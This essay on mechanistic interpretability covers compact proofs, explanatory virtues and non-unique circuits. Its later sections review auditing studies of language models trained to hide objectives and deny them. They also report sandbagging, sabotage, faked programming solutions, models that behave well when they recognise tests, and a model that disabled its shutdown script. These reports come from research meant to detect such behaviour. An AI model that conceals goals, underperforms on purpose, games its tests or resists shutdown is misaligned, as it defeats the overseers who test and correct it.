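Assuming the worst weakens what a proof can guarantee. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 10. A proof that minimizes each part separately can guarantee only 0 + 0 = 0, because it lets y be 1 in one part and 0 in the other. Moving the second part's average for each y into the first part brings the guarantee back to 10. A trick of this kind accounts for the difference between the last two rows of the table.

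Guarantees were also better when the interpretation was more faithful. The sub-cubic proofs can treat attention as depending only on size, which is nearly true. Among proofs of about the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks where this was closer to true. We can therefore use proofs to evaluate interpretations, which is hard to do by the other means discussed in earlier sections.

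The main obstacle is that small errors build up, and a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all have the same sign. A hundred independent errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 0.1, but the worst case is 1. When the researchers separately simplified each of the matrices that direct attention, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. If so, some facts about a network's performance may have no compact proof, and the researchers suggest settling for arguments about the typical case.

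Each of these proofs ends in a performance report, and the most accurate report comes from brute force, which uses no interpretation. For four numbers, brute force is the best choice when only the accuracy matters. For ten numbers there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs, so a guarantee would have to rely on structure. The interpretation is in the steps that make a proof shorter, and a reader can't recover it from the final percentage alone.

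### Explanation as compression

Shorter proofs fit a more general idea about explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) connect understanding with compression, saying that a good explanation uses regularities in the observations to describe them more briefly. For example, five frequencies and five weights can describe most of the variation in the 1.4 million scores of the network that adds modulo 113.

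But compression alone doesn't separate interpretations from performance reports. The report "It is always right" is even shorter, and a person who can add could use it to reproduce all 12,769 answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original, so only some compressions are explanations.

They define mechanistic interpretability by four requirements on its explanations:

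- Model-level: the explanation concerns the network itself and not the software around it.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- Causal-mechanistic: it follows the process from input to output without gaps, as the new mechanists also require.
- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

An accuracy figure is a falsifiable claim about the network, but it doesn't trace any process. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explicitly contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with Salmon's statistical ones, so they would not accept the sensor breakdown for the wildlife cameras as a mechanistic explanation. But they are defining one field of research, and they don't suggest that other kinds of interpretation are useless.

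Their distinction between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness is more useful here. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's, layer by layer. Comparing final answers tests only behavioural faithfulness. The clock method gives the same answers as a pizza network, so as an explanation of that network it would be behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

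To choose between rival explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes a list of explanatory virtues, drawn from Bayesian statistics and from the philosophers and scientists Thomas Kuhn, David Deutsch and Carl Hempel. The main ones, for an explanation E, are:

| Virtue | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probability of the observed data if E is true |
| Precision | How narrowly E restricts the data to expect |
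| Co-explanation | log of (probability of all the data together, given E) / (product of each item's separate probability, given E) |
| Unification | The co-explanation to expect from data in general |
| Fruitfulness | The probability, given E, of data collected later |
| Consistency | E contains no contradiction |
| Simplicity | Few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates E |
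| Being hard to vary | No small change to E increases log(accuracy) − complexity |
| Lawfulness | E appeals to general principles about networks |

Falsifiability and being causal-mechanistic are also on the list, as conditions that every explanation must meet.

Adding terms to a formula can easily improve its fit, so an explanation that is hard to vary should include only terms that improve the fit enough to justify them. *Grokking Can Be Steered* tested whether its networks used the pizza method by adding pizza terms to the clock formula. The added terms raised the explained variance by 0.19 for artificial pizza scores, but by at most 0.0012 for the networks, which is about as much as for pure noise (0.001). The terms are therefore not worth including in the formula for the networks.

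Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that research on circuits, the groups of a network's parts that together carry out a task, is weak on unification and lawfulness. Researchers usually explain one behaviour of one network at a time. The attempt to find a single algorithm for modular addition is an exception. Compact proofs do well by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standards because the guarantee measures accuracy and the proof's length measures simplicity, but nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger networks.

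How simple a network's method looks also depends on the terms used to describe it. Networks that multiply modulo p had seemed to use every frequency at once, so researchers took their method to be less interpretable than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the researchers had been listing the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 3 is the first power and 5 is the fifth, 3 × 5 is the sixth, which is 1. Multiplying numbers therefore amounts to adding their places in this list. A transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 looked complicated when the numbers were analyzed in their ordinary order, but simple when they were listed as powers. Failing to find a short explanation is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

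### Many circuits for one network

The virtues would matter less if only one explanation ever passed the basic tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether only one does, using networks small enough to examine exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

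They first looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to label its neurons as logical steps consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

Their second approach started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They changed the value of an intermediate step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly. Each algorithm fitted in at least one place.

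As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but not to one.

The first test, whether a circuit gives the right outputs by itself, measures the performance of part of a network. Its failure to single out one circuit is unsurprising, since perfect accuracy could not distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. The second test's failure is more troubling because that test intervenes on intermediate steps, which makes it harder to pass.

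Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. A pragmatist can say that explanations need not be unique as long as they let people predict and control the network. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and make identical predictions. Alternatively, researchers could set stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. Choosing the simplest candidate isn't enough, because in these experiments it did not single out one explanation, and an extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

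The conflict may also be smaller than the numbers suggest. If 85 circuits can each compute XOR alone, the network has a lot of redundancy, and a good explanation could report that. The circuits are competing explanations only if someone claims that the network uses one of them and not the others. The hundreds of labels for a single circuit are harder to reconcile, but XOR has only four basic inputs, so the labels have little to match, whereas a formula for modular addition has to match more than a million scores. Even so, the dispute over clocks and pizzas shows that a richer task doesn't guarantee agreement.

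Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has a single ideal explanation, given by its own internal computations. This view is compatible with the XOR results, because there could be one true explanation even if the usual tests can't identify it. But the results do make passing those tests weaker evidence that an explanation is the true one. Compact proofs offer another way to choose between explanations, since a more faithful explanation should give a better guarantee for the same length of proof, though two explanations could still tie.

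Exhaustive searches are impossible in large networks, but the problem doesn't seem to be limited to small ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models, and found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples that define a behaviour with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes a method that guarantees stability. Such a guarantee would exclude circuits that depend on the choice of examples, but several stable circuits could still fit the same network.

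## Auditing a language model with and without access to its internals

Méloux and colleagues searched tiny XOR networks for every possible explanation, but nobody can do that with a large language model. Researchers can still test whether interpretation tools find anything true by training a known fault into a model and asking people who don't know what the fault is to find it. They call this an auditing game.

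The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a version of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, which are networks that score a model's replies during training in place of human raters. According to the research review *AI safety at the frontier*, the researchers made up 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and trained the model on invented documents reporting that reward models have them. They then trained it on conversations that exploited 47 of the biases. They also trained it to conceal the objective when questioned, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* explains.

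The researchers held back the other five biases as a check. If the model had only learned 47 separate habits, there would have been no reason for the other five to appear in its replies. If it had learned to do whatever reward models rate highly, it would exploit all the biases described in the documents. It did exploit the extra five. "It tries to please reward models" is an interpretation in the narrow sense, and the main support for it came from the model's outputs. But Marks and colleagues knew which outputs to look at, which an auditor would not.

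### What the winning teams had

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective:

| Teams | Training data | Model weights | Sparse autoencoders | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| One | No | No | No | No |

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. The two teams with SAEs soon found features related to bias in reward models. According to United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, auditors used such features to find the invented documents in the training data, sometimes after a search by meaning had failed. In other cases, the search worked equally well.

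The third team succeeded by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. The team began the reply with a private note that included the words "I should remember not to mention". Prefilling uses only the model's outputs, but the fourth team, which had ordinary access through Anthropic's API, did not find the objective.

The winners had the training data as well as the weights, and no team had one without the other, so the result doesn't establish that auditors need to look inside a model. The wildlife camera table had the same kind of gap, with no daytime pictures from sensor B. With one team in each of two conditions, differences in skill or luck could also have affected the result.

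The third team's success shows that SAEs were not necessary. Access to the data may have mattered more than access to the internals, because the invented documents stated the biases outright, and an auditor who found one of these documents was close to the answer. As *AI safety at the frontier* points out, real training data may contain nothing so explicit. People who already knew the objective later compared eight techniques and found data analysis and SAE features the most effective, but keyword searches worked only for someone who knew what to search for.

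The model's outputs also revealed its objective when it was not writing as an assistant. Marks and colleagues had it write the user's next message, and 1.2% of the samples revealed something about reward-model bias. When they had it continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% did. If the samples are independent, someone who reads twenty of these continuations has a 1 − 0.886²⁰ ≈ 91% chance of seeing at least one that reveals something about the bias. Auditors call these techniques black-box because the techniques don't examine the model's internals, but a customer with an ordinary chat window can't use them.

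### The same objective in another model

Those leaks almost disappeared when some of the same researchers rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, used the original documents but a simpler way of training the behaviour and its concealment. Before the concealment training, the model readily attributed its odd habits to flaws in reward models. After that training, it described one of these habits, giving probabilities as odds, as something it found helpful, and both ways of getting it to write as someone else almost never revealed the objective.

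Sheshadri and colleagues used an SAE to list the twenty features most active at the point where the assistant's turn begins. One of them was also active on the invented documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding a country's population in brackets, recommending a film or encouraging the user to vote. This is some evidence that the model's habits had something in common internally, which a list of them would not show.

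The evidence is weakened because the researchers already knew the objective when they picked the feature, and they did not report suppressing it to see whether the habits stopped. In the original Llama model, the feature was mainly active on technical and scientific text, including chemistry. An auditor who looked up its usual meaning might have dismissed it, and Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether it would have helped a team win.

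### Automated auditors

A person can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards she knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with a language model that could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won the original game in 13% of its runs. It tended to stick to its early guesses, so the developers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%. They found that interpretability tools and searching the data by meaning were both key to winning. But they had used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may overstate its ability.

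In one run, internal evidence from the agent's interpretability tool suggested that the target recommended bottled water too often. The agent then tested this hypothesis by chatting with the target, and the target's outputs confirmed it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison much broader, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours. These included flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming tasks. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, using either documents describing it or example conversations. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by a method called KTO that also penalised confessions.

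The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model now more than a year old. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Added to ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Runs won |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
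| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without the helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by another automated auditor, Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the technique and returned all the results at once. Without the helper, the investigator often neglected the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw-text continuation, the investigator never tried it.

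Five of the tools used internals. Their average result depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target:

| Behaviour planted by | Confession discouraged by | Internal tools compared with plain chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 6.7 points better |
| Conversations | Imitation | About the same |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

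These differences nearly cancel, so on average the internal tools did no better than plain chat. Much of the reason is honesty steering, which misled the investigator by making targets report faults they didn't have. By my arithmetic, the other four tools averaged about 3 points above plain chat. One of the best was the activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. It beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

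Results for individual targets varied far more than the averages. One target criticised proposals to regulate AI whenever users discussed specific legislation. In one set-up, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with prefilling and a helper. Another target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped the investigator find this. When the investigator had the target write users' messages, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

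Some failures occurred after a tool had found the right evidence. With the model that faked programming solutions, SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator didn't think of the hypothesis they supported and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have thought of it, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. The numbers therefore measure a tool as used by one investigator, and may understate what the tool can reveal.

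These results may also overstate how well the black-box tools would work elsewhere. Raw-text continuation with a helper won more than 80% of runs on targets trained on documents, because such targets tend to produce text like those documents. On targets trained with conversations and KTO, no tool, black-box or white-box, beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A run could also win despite nine wrong guesses, which might leave a real auditor with nine false suspicions to check.

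The black-box auditors were also trying to interpret the model, but they worked from its outputs. Chatting, prefilling and reading internal features all produce evidence about what the target's function is, and none of them requires a score against correct answers, so this is not a comparison of interpretation with performance reports.

How useful outputs are for auditing depends on how much a model writes down. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied models with biases planted in a clinical setting and measured how often their written reasoning openly relied on the bias. This rate correlated at 0.79 with the success of auditors who used only black-box tools. Auditors will find it harder to detect a bias that affects a model's answers but not its written reasoning.

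Deliberate failure, as when a company makes a strong model perform like a weaker one, is even harder to catch. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Sheshadri et al., 2025) reports that black-box access was not enough to identify such models. Extra training could bring out hidden ability, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not failing on purpose, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. Open misconduct is easier to detect. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) reports that one person with an automated auditor identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide it, and flagged neither of two harmless models.

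### A misalignment rate of zero

Unlike in an auditing game, nobody knows the correct answer when a company audits a new model before release, and a good score on the tests may have several explanations.

Internal analysis can change how researchers interpret a test score. In 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a misalignment rate of 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recounts that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, subtracted it and ran the tests again. The misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

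The 8% is also a test result, but for an altered model, like the losses that Nanda and colleagues measured after removing frequencies from their addition network. It is not the model's true rate, because the subtraction only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests. It supports the explanation only to the extent that subtracting an unrelated direction would not have had the same effect. The internal analysis gave a reason to stop treating 0% as evidence of good behaviour in general.

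Later system cards, the reports that companies publish on a new model's testing, describe the same tension. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 behaved about as well in its tests as Opus 4.8 and better than other developers' models. It still sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and the internal analyses indicated that it recognised them as transgressions at the time. According to a summary of the card by the company Digital Applied (2026), in coding tasks with a high risk of cheating the grader, about 24% of training episodes contained signs that the model registered it was being graded. It almost never said so in writing. This affected how it presented its work, for instance by hedging, but did not affect the code, so a score for the code alone would not have detected it.

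OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, said low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way, because the model so often recognised tests. OpenAI also conceded that if the model covertly underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

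Auditors can sometimes resolve such doubts without analyzing a model's internals. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. A count of these incidents would have looked alarming. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they reworded the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time, which supported this interpretation.

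Incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, rather than analysis of the models' internals, prompted the main change in Anthropic's view of its own models that autumn. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cited these incidents when it raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

### What the work is for

Results like these contribute to a dispute about whether studying networks' internal mechanisms is worth the effort. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that years of such work have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves, and they blame a mistaken assumption at its foundation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues interpret this criticism as a charge of reductionism, which they reject.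 They argue that biologists study mechanisms in ecosystems, organs and cells without treating any of these levels as the only real one, and that a mechanistic account of a network can likewise describe large parts as well as single neurons.

This answers the objection in principle, but Hendrycks and Hiscott also complain about results, and only results can answer that. *AuditBench* partly supports their complaint, since SAEs brought little benefit on average. The Sonnet 4.5 case counts against it, although subtracting one direction is crude and requires very little knowledge of the network's parts.

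The DeepMind team reached a similar verdict on its own work but did not abandon it. The team had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, which it judged by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed a network's activity, but it could not tell how useful a given reduction in error was. When it tested a practical prediction, that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, the prediction proved largely false. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* therefore proposes that researchers try the simplest methods first and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tasks chosen because success would indicate progress towards a larger goal. Nanda (2025) presents this as a move away from complete reverse-engineering in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

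Scoring an interpretation doesn't turn it into a performance report. The 58.0% in *AuditBench* measures the performance of the investigator and its tool, but the investigator's answer, such as "this model flatters its users", is still a claim about the target model. Similarly, a medical student's diagnosis is still about the patient after an examiner grades it.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) raises a more serious worry about which methods will survive. It argues that interpretability research has drawbacks that black-box methods avoid, so judging both by the same task will favour methods that score well over methods that produce understanding. The DeepMind team had already argued that a proxy task can itself test understanding, citing the game by Marks and colleagues as an example. That reply works only if players can't win without understanding the model, and to some extent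 they can. An auditor who gets a model to repeat its training documents learns what the model does, which is all the game requires, but nothing about how the network does it. No auditing score so far measures explanatory faithfulness as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it.

The team notes that a proxy can mislead. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do very well on a benchmark full of them but miss strategic deception. Spotting such a flaw requires an idea of what deception is apart from the benchmark, and Williams and colleagues think conceptual work is useful here. They ask whether current models have the states that lying requires, and how anyone could identify those states. Anthropic's statement that a model recognised its actions as transgressions depends on the answers to these questions.

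"Feature" can mean either a pattern of activity inside a network or what that pattern represents. In the rebuilt Llama model, the researchers had located the pattern exactly, but what it represented was much less clear, because it was active when the model exploited a bias, on documents about reward models, and on chemistry. An auditor could use the pattern to win the auditing game without knowing what it represented.
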